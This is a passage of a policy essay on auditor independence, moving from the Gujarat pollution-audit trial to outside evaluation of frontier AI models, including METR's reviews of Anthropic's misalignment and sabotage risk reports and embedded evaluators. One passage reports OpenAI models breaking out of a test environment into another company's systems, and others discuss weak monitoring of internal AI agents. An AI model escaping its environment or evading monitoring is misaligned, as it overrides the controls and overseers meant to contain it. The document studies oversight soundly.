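Interviews with New York's bias auditors suggest that a client who chooses and pays an auditor gains some influence over the work. Finding out how the reports would have differed if someone else had chosen and paid the auditors takes an experiment. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran one on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, with the state's pollution control board, and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

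### How plants bought their audits

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the ordinary system, most of these plants hired a private audit firm, whose team visited for about a day in each of three seasons. The team measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler smoke, then reported to both the plant and the board.

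The rules looked strict. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. The board could close a plant that failed to submit a report or broke its pollution limits.

The prices suggested that many auditors did not do the work. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees (about $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Auditors could charge so little by skipping measurements, and a plant had little reason to complain if the report showed that it complied. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished because the board did not follow them up, but lost the case.

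### The four changes

The trial covered all 473 plants subject to these private audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants under a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

- Random assignment: the researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result.
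- Central payment: auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant from a common fund, enough for proper measurements and a modest profit.
- Repeat measurements: staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, at the same points in the plant and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
- Pay for accuracy: in the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched those of the colleges. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

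To score an auditor, the researchers subtracted the college's reading for each pollutant from the auditor's and divided the result by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings, which put different pollutants on one scale. For example, if an auditor reported 140, the college measured 200 and the standard deviation was 120, the score was −0.5. The researchers then averaged the scores for water and air. A weakness of averaging is that a reading that was too high for one pollutant could cancel out one that was too low for another. But the bonus did not depend on whether the plant passed, so an auditor gained nothing by being lenient or harsh.

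Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at plants under the ordinary system, without telling the auditors beforehand. This let the researchers compare reported and measured pollution in both groups.

### False reports and readings just below the limit

The table gives approximate shares of all pollution readings, calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

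| Readings | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Excess compliance in auditors' reports | 29 points | 5 points |
| Just below the limit, according to auditors | 37% | 18% |
| Just below the limit, according to the colleges | 10% | 9% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. False reporting was clearest for particles in boiler smoke, which the law limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported 73% of plants as just below that limit, but the colleges found only 19% there and 59% above it.

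The colleges' readings did not bunch below the limit as the auditors' did. Bunching alone would not prove fraud, since plants may clean their smoke just enough to comply, or the regulator may have set a limit that most plants could already meet. But in either case the colleges' readings would have bunched too. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who never took a sample could not have known that a plant was clean, but could safely make up a figure just under the limit.

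The reform did not end false reporting. Auditors still reported that 39% of the plants under the reform were just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements.

The same audit firms reported differently under the two systems, so the reform's apparent effect did not come only from better auditors joining the reformed system. Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, readings from plants in the reformed system were still 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance.

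The comparison is incomplete because about 30% of the plants filed no audit report in a given year, though the share was similar in both groups. Statistical corrections for the missing reports left the main result on compliance nearly unchanged. The colleges' sample of ordinary plants was also not fully random, because the researchers favoured plants whose auditors worked under both systems.

### How much the plants cleaned up

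About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at those with reformed audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the four economists' own research network, gives the reduction as 28% for air and water pollutants together. Nearly all of the reduction came from water pollutants. The estimated fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

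The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group also affected the average. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argued against capping the readings because those plants had long records of violations, so the high readings were probably genuine.

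The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where the reading was up to 1.5 times the limit. A plant therefore risked these penalties from a truthful report mainly if it polluted far above the limit.

### Why nobody can say which part worked

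Every reformed plant got all the changes together, so the trial measured the combined effect of assignment, payment and repeat checks, with the bonus added in the second year. Testing every combination of the four changes would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too few in each to give clear results.

The researchers also expected the parts of the reform to depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, the auditor has a reason to seem lenient even when paid centrally, which also weakens repeat checks. If the fee is generous but nobody checks the readings, the auditor can make up the readings and keep the money or share it with the plant. An auditor assigned at random for a fee of 15,000 rupees cannot afford to measure anything.

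The pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, while reported pollution at ordinary plants stayed roughly flat. This suggests that the bonus itself made auditors more truthful. But the researchers also reassigned auditors at the start of that year, so some of the jump may have come from new auditors seeing a plant for the first time.

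The evidence for the repeat checks is weaker. Once the colleges began visiting ordinary plants, audit firms reported more accurately at such plants if one of their clients had recently been checked. The firms seem to have realised that any plant could now be checked.

### Later evidence on selection and rotation

Italy later changed how auditors were chosen, on a much larger scale. Mayors used to choose the auditors of their towns' budgets, but a 2011 reform replaced this with a random draw. Towns switched at different times between 2012 and 2015, as their sitting auditors' terms ended. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compares towns that had switched with those that had not yet done so. Towns with a randomly drawn auditor increased their net budget surplus by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. Their property tax revenue rose by more than 20%, mainly because they taxed more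 property, not because they raised rates.

The draw broke many local ties, cutting the share of auditors who lived in the town they audited from 31% to less than 1%. The effects came mainly from places where the new auditor lived at least an hour away. This is better evidence on selection than the Gujarat trial provides, but the reform also ended reappointments and brought in almost 14,000 new auditors. In small towns, the newcomers accounted for most of the improvement. The study measured the towns' finances, not whether the auditors' reports were true. In 2019, large municipalities won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee, which suggests that they valued the choice.

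The evidence for rotation, which means replacing auditors after a fixed period, is weaker. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. But it also cites a study of financial auditing that found few benefits from replacing the lead partner, apart from more corrections to company accounts in the first two years. Rotation does little if the client chooses the replacement. Gujarat's ordinary system already had a three-year limit, and its auditors still filed false reports on a large scale.

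In a companion study, the Gujarat researchers also tested extra visits by the board's own inspectors, with disappointing results. According to their grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the improvements were costly because the board had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. 3ie, which helped to fund the trial, reports that the revised scheme cited the study. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plants nor the board's officials can choose them. The plants still pay for the audits, but at a fixed price. This shows that companies can pay for audits without being able to reward a lenient auditor. The EU has not achieved this with the fees that providers pay to notified bodies. J-PAL's account of the scheme gives no figures on how accurate audits have been since the change. Duflo and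 colleagues had warned that the effect might fade, for example if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

India's national government has since issued the Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). The rules require random assignment and bar auditors from reviewing their own earlier work, but leave fees and payment to later guidelines. Those guidelines will be important, because an unrealistically low fee was one reason Gujarat's first system failed.

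### How far the result applies to AI

Raji and colleagues cite the Gujarat trial to argue that technology companies should not choose or directly pay the auditors of their AI systems. They suggest that a regulator or accreditation body could choose the auditor, or that a central fund could pay. But in summarizing the trial, they attribute the gain in accuracy to payment from a common pool, which was only one of the four parts. A government that set up a fund but let companies keep choosing their auditors would be trying something the trial did not test.

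The result applies best to AI systems whose errors people can count. For the program that ranks job applications, a regulator could pick an auditor at random, charge the provider a fixed fee and have a second team recalculate one audit in five from the same logs. This check could be more exact than the one in Gujarat, because pollution changes from day to day, while a stored version of a ranking program will usually give the same applications the same scores. Such checks can find what a first reviewer missed, as the State Comptroller's review of New York's published audits showed.

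But two teams can agree and both be wrong. The sepsis model's results, for example, depended heavily on how researchers defined sepsis. Two evaluators who used the same poor definition would get matching results and both earn the accuracy bonus. An evaluator who chose a better definition would disagree with the second team and lose money. Paying for accuracy works only where people have already agreed on what to measure, which was the main point in dispute in the sepsis case.

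Many of AI companies' safety promises are even harder to check. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that key commitments may be subjective or open to interpretation, so a company could pass by meeting a low standard. If a company promises "adequate safeguards", two honest reviewers may reach different conclusions, and better measurement would not settle the disagreement. Random assignment would still remove the reviewer's reason to please the company. But without a reliable repeat check, it would be hard to tell a careful reviewer from one who took the fixed fee and did very little.

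Gujarat's auditors could take their own samples of waste water, although plants knew when they were coming and could run their filters that day. AI evaluators, by contrast, usually need the company to give them the system, the data and the records. Raji and colleagues describe how HireVue, a seller of hiring software, controlled both the scope of an audit it had commissioned and the publicity about the results. Choosing the auditor by lot would not have changed what the auditor was allowed to see. The Indian rules give government-assigned auditors the authority to enter premises, take samples and obtain documents. AI evaluators would need a similar legal right.

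A lottery also needs enough qualified entrants. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms worked in Gujarat, and more of them wanted to join the reformed system than it could use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of leading AI companies, says that payment should not depend on an audit's results, but warns that excluding every expert with a conflict of interest could leave too few auditors. Sterz (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, calls it a strong safeguard to make audits mandatory and prevent the company from selecting the auditor. That safeguard would be weaker if only three or four organisations could do the audits and all of them hoped to sell the company other services.

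Evaluators also need time to learn a complex system. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. Italy's three-year terms without reappointment are one way to do this, and they would suit continuous risk management better than drawing a new evaluator for every update.

More truthful AI audits would change companies' behaviour only if a bad result had consequences. In the year before the trial, the Gujarat board had cut off the electricity or water of about one plant in ten. New York's law has no such penalty for a low impact ratio, whoever chooses the auditor.

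## Frontier AI models: outside evaluators on the developer's terms

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, fall under a different chapter of the EU AI Act from high-risk systems, and Article 9 does not apply to them. Much like the provider of a ranking program, their developers still undertake to track a model's risks for as long as anyone uses it, and they claim that the residual risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators now test some of these claims for frontier models, the most capable ones. Each developer chooses its own evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat did before the reform, and decides what they see and, to a large extent, what they may publish.

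### The EU Code of Practice

The Act's strictest rules for models cover those with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm in the EU. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate such a model and reduce its risks, but the Act does not require an outside evaluator.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. It is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The main rule, in Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety and security chapter, is that signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). To qualify, evaluators need relevant expertise, sound information security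 and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. The company must give them adequate access, information and time.

Under Appendix 3.5, a company needs no outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full assessment. The second is when the company searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. In that second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

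The company is the first to judge whether either exception applies. Excusing a company that cannot find an evaluator is reasonable while few organisations can do this work, but a company that would rather not have one loses little if the shortage continues. The Code also lets the company choose its evaluator, as a provider chooses a notified body, but without the accreditation system that supervises notified bodies.

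OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rule on outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign, so it has to find another way to show that it meets the Act's requirements.

### AEF-1

"Adequate" access and time can mean very different things to a company and an evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for a credible independent evaluation. Adan and colleagues summarise them as follows:

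- Access: the evaluators can put any questions they like to the model and, ideally, examine its internal workings.
- Computing resources: they have enough to repeat their tests and explore unexpected results.
- Time: they have long enough for a thorough assessment.
- Control of the analysis: they decide on the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.

The condition on time matters because developers have demanded results on extremely short deadlines, according to reports cited in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). An evaluator who receives a model on Monday and must report on Friday can run the tests she already has, but has no time to design a new one to explain a strange result.

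An evaluator who decides how her findings are presented has editorial control. She can publish an unfavourable conclusion in her own words, although she may still have to leave out trade secrets.

None of these four conditions specifies who pays the evaluator. Evaluators could have all the access and time they need and still hope the developer will hire them again, an incentive that Gujarat's reform removed. The conditions also depend on the developer's agreement. Only the developer can supply an unreleased model, so an evaluator who insists on AEF-1 may not get the job.

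### METR and Anthropic's risk reports

The best-documented reviews of this kind concern Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic publishes reports in which it argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of these reports.

The first review was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that two of its models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, and it gave METR drafts both with and without the passages it planned to withhold from the public.

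In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a February report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of people who used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing made the answers hard to trust. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In a hypothetical survey where nine of ten people say a model cannot replace a researcher and the tenth leaves the question blank, counting the blank as a "no" would let the company report that all ten agreed, even though the tenth may have had doubts.

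METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic then planned changes to the report. METR published one review of the original text and another that accounted for the expected changes, and recommended that readers use the first. The two reviews let readers see both the problem in the original report and the planned fix, which a corrected report alone would have hidden.

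### The October 2026 review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a long section on misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that a severe and widespread hidden flaw in them is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the serious harm from other kinds of flaws.

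Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to remove any part of the text, but it removed nothing. After comments from Anthropic, METR made small changes to the wording and method but did not change its conclusions.

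METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk from its models as of July was low. The reviewers reached this view mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and put less weight on the company's safeguards or training. A model that lacks this capability may pose little risk even if its training has failed, so the reviewers could agree with Anthropic's conclusion and still call its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

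Anthropic removed nothing from the review, but it had withheld some examples from the public version of its own report. Those examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much and could not have discovered the mistake.

For continuous risk management, METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself. A working safeguard may keep working for a while, but an argument that a model is too weak to do serious harm no longer holds once the company builds a stronger one. How soon that happens depends on how fast the company's models are improving, which METR was measuring at the same time.

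### The November 2026 assessment

METR's evaluators had much better access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the terms. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and they interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

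METR says its evaluators saw data on several stages of training, the computing power each stage used, test scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). But they did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

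METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Both figures are uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, and its estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included other developers' models in the analysis.

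Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic told METR it wanted to keep out confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research could help less careful companies speed up theirs, but a company that only wanted to protect its commercial lead would give the same reason.

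The redactions matter because the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Readers could reasonably have trusted METR to report a simple count, but a different expert might have drawn a different conclusion from this evidence, and the redactions prevent outside experts from assessing it themselves.

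Redactions on this scale were also new. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In it, METR stated that the companies had hidden nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

### Just below two

METR also published a companion review of Anthropic's public August report on automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

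The public sentence was true if the central estimate was right, but a reader could take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 as easily as 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic wrote that threshold and had revised it since its previous risk report. Such a revision may well be an improvement, but Anthropic also judges whether its models have crossed the threshold.

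On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on observations of current models. The timing suggests that METR may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic was collecting the same data and might have made the same decision anyway.

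These reviews give a mixed picture of self-assessment. METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion each time in 2026, so the company does not seem to have been hiding an obvious danger. But in supporting and presenting that conclusion, Anthropic miscounted an answer, expressed more confidence than the evidence justified, and published a sentence that left out how close the estimate was to two. The company's managers may have been aware of the uncertainty, since it was in the private version, but the public learned of it only because an outsider had read both versions.

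Outsiders without such access also made mistakes. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Six weeks before the assessment, Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times. An independent evaluator with only public data would probably have been further from METR's final figure than the company.

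All of this depended on Anthropic's consent. It could have vetoed the October review, and no law required it to commission one. A company with worse results could refuse to take part, or stop after the first bad review, much as some New York employers paid for bias audits and then did not post them. METR's reviews are therefore weak evidence about developers that never invited it. Anthropic might also be less open next time if it gets only criticism for being open.

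### Evaluators inside the company

Before 2026, most outside evaluators tested a model through the same kind of remote connection customers use. They could ask the model questions, but could not see how the company used it internally or who dealt with the warnings it produced. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee doing similar work.

Charnock and colleagues describe two early trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not question the model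 involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators continuing access (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised employee-like access too. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

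Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team this access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reports that the team has six members, who received company hardware and a place to work. They have almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

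The October misalignment review did not use the new access, because METR had agreed to the review earlier. The November assessment began before the announcement and ended two weeks after it, so it is the closest to a first result. It shows that the public may not see the evidence even when a developer gives up its veto. METR could publish a conclusion that Anthropic might have disliked, but Anthropic could still redact the reasons for it.

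Anthropic also named SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It said evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

Accenture is a difficult case under that rule. Kalkar and colleagues report that Accenture and Anthropic have set up a full-service evaluation practice, which they cite as an example of a developer commissioning and paying for the evaluation. The two companies also formed a joint business group in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's corporate clients. Accenture has enough other income that losing the evaluation work would not ruin it, but a severe report on Claude could make it harder for its consultants to sell services based on Claude.

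### Familiarity and dependence

The case for embedding is strongest for continuous risk management. An evaluator who stays through many updates already knows the company's systems, so she can check whether last month's repair still works and notice problems that nobody thought to put in the contract. Charnock and colleagues also argue that a company can protect sensitive systems better in its own offices than when it gives an evaluator access from elsewhere. One evaluator, METR, disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and had later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

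IEEE's scheme ranks "embedded" evaluation lowest for independence, but the term there refers to evaluation by the developer's own staff. METR's team is closer to the integrated form, in which separately managed and funded evaluators work beside the developers. METR does not seem to need the company's money, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

METR depends on Anthropic because access to a leading AI company makes its work valuable, and Anthropic can end that access. Gyges concludes that METR is "not meaningfully independent", that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have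 to withdraw from an audit.

METR's published work is the best answer to this criticism. It called Anthropic's report far from adequate and suggested that Anthropic's threshold had already been crossed, and an evaluator that only wanted to please the company is unlikely to have done either. But TÜV Rheinland's auditors also recorded faults at the breast implant maker PIP and still played them down. The new arrangement at Anthropic is less than two months old, so it is too early to tell whether anything similar will happen there.

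The criticism about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. A bank cannot remove its supervisor, and the supervisor can order it to change its practices, whereas METR can only report. In the terms of the 2011 guidance for US banks, METR has competence and a reason to find faults, but its influence depends on the company's goodwill and on public embarrassment.

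Charnock and colleagues propose several terms to strengthen embedded evaluators without a new law:

- The evaluators get any information they ask for unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, which it must tell them.
- They publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company may remove only sensitive information, and the evaluators disclose whether the removals affect the conclusions.
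- The company names a senior person who must answer the findings, and publishes which recommendations it will follow.
- Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body and, as the practice matures, to a government body if the company does not act.

A contract could also impose a cooling-off period before an evaluator may join the company, to limit the influence of future jobs and friendships. Only rotating evaluators would restore a fresh viewpoint, with some loss of continuity.

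The second of these terms would have made a difference in November if the parties had defined "sensitive" narrowly. Under the actual terms, Anthropic could remove anything that was not public, and it removed most of the best evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote for herself, goes further and argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. A financial auditor can check accounts against established rules, but researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If she is right, an evaluator's certificate would be much less useful than the data behind it. Until researchers have such methods, she wants the evidence to be public so that other experts can argue about it.

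### Licensed verification organisations

Some US legislators want public authorities to license outside evaluators, instead of relying on companies to invite them. These independent verification organisations (IVOs) would be expert bodies approved to check AI systems against set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that promote or carry out independent evaluation, list the state laws passed by autumn 2026. The table adds the federal proposals pending in early December, as described by the news site Transformer in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

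| Measure | Status | What it provides for | Must the developer take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Passed September 2026 | The state designates qualified IVOs | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | A pilot in which the state selects up to five IVOs | Pilot only |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | An independent audit every year from 2028 | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer |
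| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026, since revised | As introduced, an assessment every six months by a licensed IVO | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer |
| MONITOR Act (federal) | Proposed | Approval before an advanced model's release | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Yes |

Licensing solves part of the problem, because the authority can refuse organisations that lack skill or have ties to developers, and can withdraw the licence if their work is poor. Notified bodies in the EU are already licensed in this way. But PIP's certifier had official approval too, and California's law doesn't require companies to hire an IVO, so careless companies could avoid evaluation while careful ones used it to advertise their care.

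Illinois removes that choice by requiring large developers, from 2028, to retain an outside auditor every year. The auditor must check that the developer complies with the law, including the requirement to publish its approach to catastrophic risk. The word "retain" suggests that the developer will choose and pay the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's ordinary system. Kalkar and colleagues recommend separating the payer from the evaluator, and discuss a fund from which an intermediary could pay the IVOs.

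A compliance audit is also more limited than METR's reviews. It checks only whether a company kept its promises, which is easy to do if they are vague or lenient, while METR could assess whether the argument for safety was sound.

Kalkar and colleagues raise another objection to both IVOs and embedding. Nearly all current proposals concern a few frontier companies and catastrophic risks, yet a model's risk also depends on its use. The same model might draft emails for one customer and rank job applications for another, and only the second use may need an independent evaluation. They want each finding to apply to one version of a model in one setting, and to lapse when either changes. Under that rule, the warehouse operator could not learn from METR's verdict on Anthropic's July models whether a hiring tool built on one of them rejects people with gaps in their work history.

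### Government evaluators

Government institutes do not need developers' fees. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, is publicly funded and tests leading models before and after release. But it has relied largely on developers' cooperation for access. This is also METR's main weakness, though it is milder for the institute because a company would find it more awkward to refuse a government than a nonprofit.

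Public bodies also differ in how much they can do themselves. The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the Act. Adan and colleagues, in their study of joint tests by government institutes, classify it as having run tests that others designed. An authority in that position can repeat a test but may struggle to judge whether it was the right test to run.

The three federal proposals would give government evaluators power that METR lacks. According to Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. They differ in how early the government would step in. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Approval at that point would come too late for some of the risks METR studied, because a company can use a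 model for its own research for months before releasing it. The draft SAFE AI Act would already have evaluators inside the company during those months. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, so a company that ignored a warning would have more to lose.

Government evaluators could also solve the problem of redaction. Anthropic's reason for hiding evidence from competitors does not apply to an official bound to secrecy. As a more immediate step, Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full METR report and whatever else Anthropic knows. Legislators could then check whether the hidden evidence supports the published conclusion, although the public would still have to trust them.

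Government evaluators have weaknesses too. An AI company can pay far more than a government for the same skills, so evaluators who hope to work there later have a reason to stay on good terms with it. A new administration can also change what government evaluators look for. In November 2026, Amodei called for a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. A company that helps write the rules for its own inspectors deserves some suspicion, but most of Amodei's proposals would take away choices that Anthropic now makes itself, such as whether to admit evaluators.

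None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress acted early in 2027, those evaluators would not be in place until the second half of 2028. By then, at the pace METR measured, Anthropic would have made progress that would have taken more than three years at its earlier rate.

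## A proposal to grade independence when audits use AI

A provider that must evaluate its system after every update has good reason to use AI agents, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. An agent can reread every rejected job application overnight, which a recruiter cannot do. But suppose the program that ranks the applications and the agent that audits it run on the same commercial language model. If the model undervalues foreign degrees, the program will rank applicants who hold them too low, and the agent will probably agree with the rankings. The auditor could miss this fault even if it belonged to another company, with its own budget and the right to publish.

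IEEE asks evaluators to test any tool they share with the developers, but its scheme doesn't grade how much the two sides share. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (September 2026), Ghanem and Al-Bander propose scoring each audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, what technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence.

### The three scales

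| Grade | Control of the auditor | Shared technology | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model and version, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Another version of the model, with shared tools, safety filters or hosting | Ordinary logs, which the company or its supplier could rewrite |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | Another supplier's model and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed records that nobody can change unnoticed once filed |
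| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI model or other trained component, and a separate route to the data | Records from protected hardware that identifies the code it ran |

On the control scale, the ranking program's own engineers would score 0 and the provider's compliance department would usually score 1. New York's bias auditors would score 2, because the employer or vendor hires them. The auditors in Gujarat's reformed system, whom the researchers drew by lot and paid from a common fund, come close to 3. Ghanem and Al-Bander also list notified bodies under 3, but a provider usually chooses and pays its notified body, so most would score 2 by the wording of the scale.

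An auditing agent scores 0 for technology if it runs on the same version of the same model as the system it audits, 1 if it runs on a newer version, and 2 if it runs on a competitor's model with its own tools. An ordinary program that recalculates the selection rates by fixed rules can score 3, as can a person who rereads the applications. If a supplier refuses to disclose which model it uses, the audit can score at most 1.

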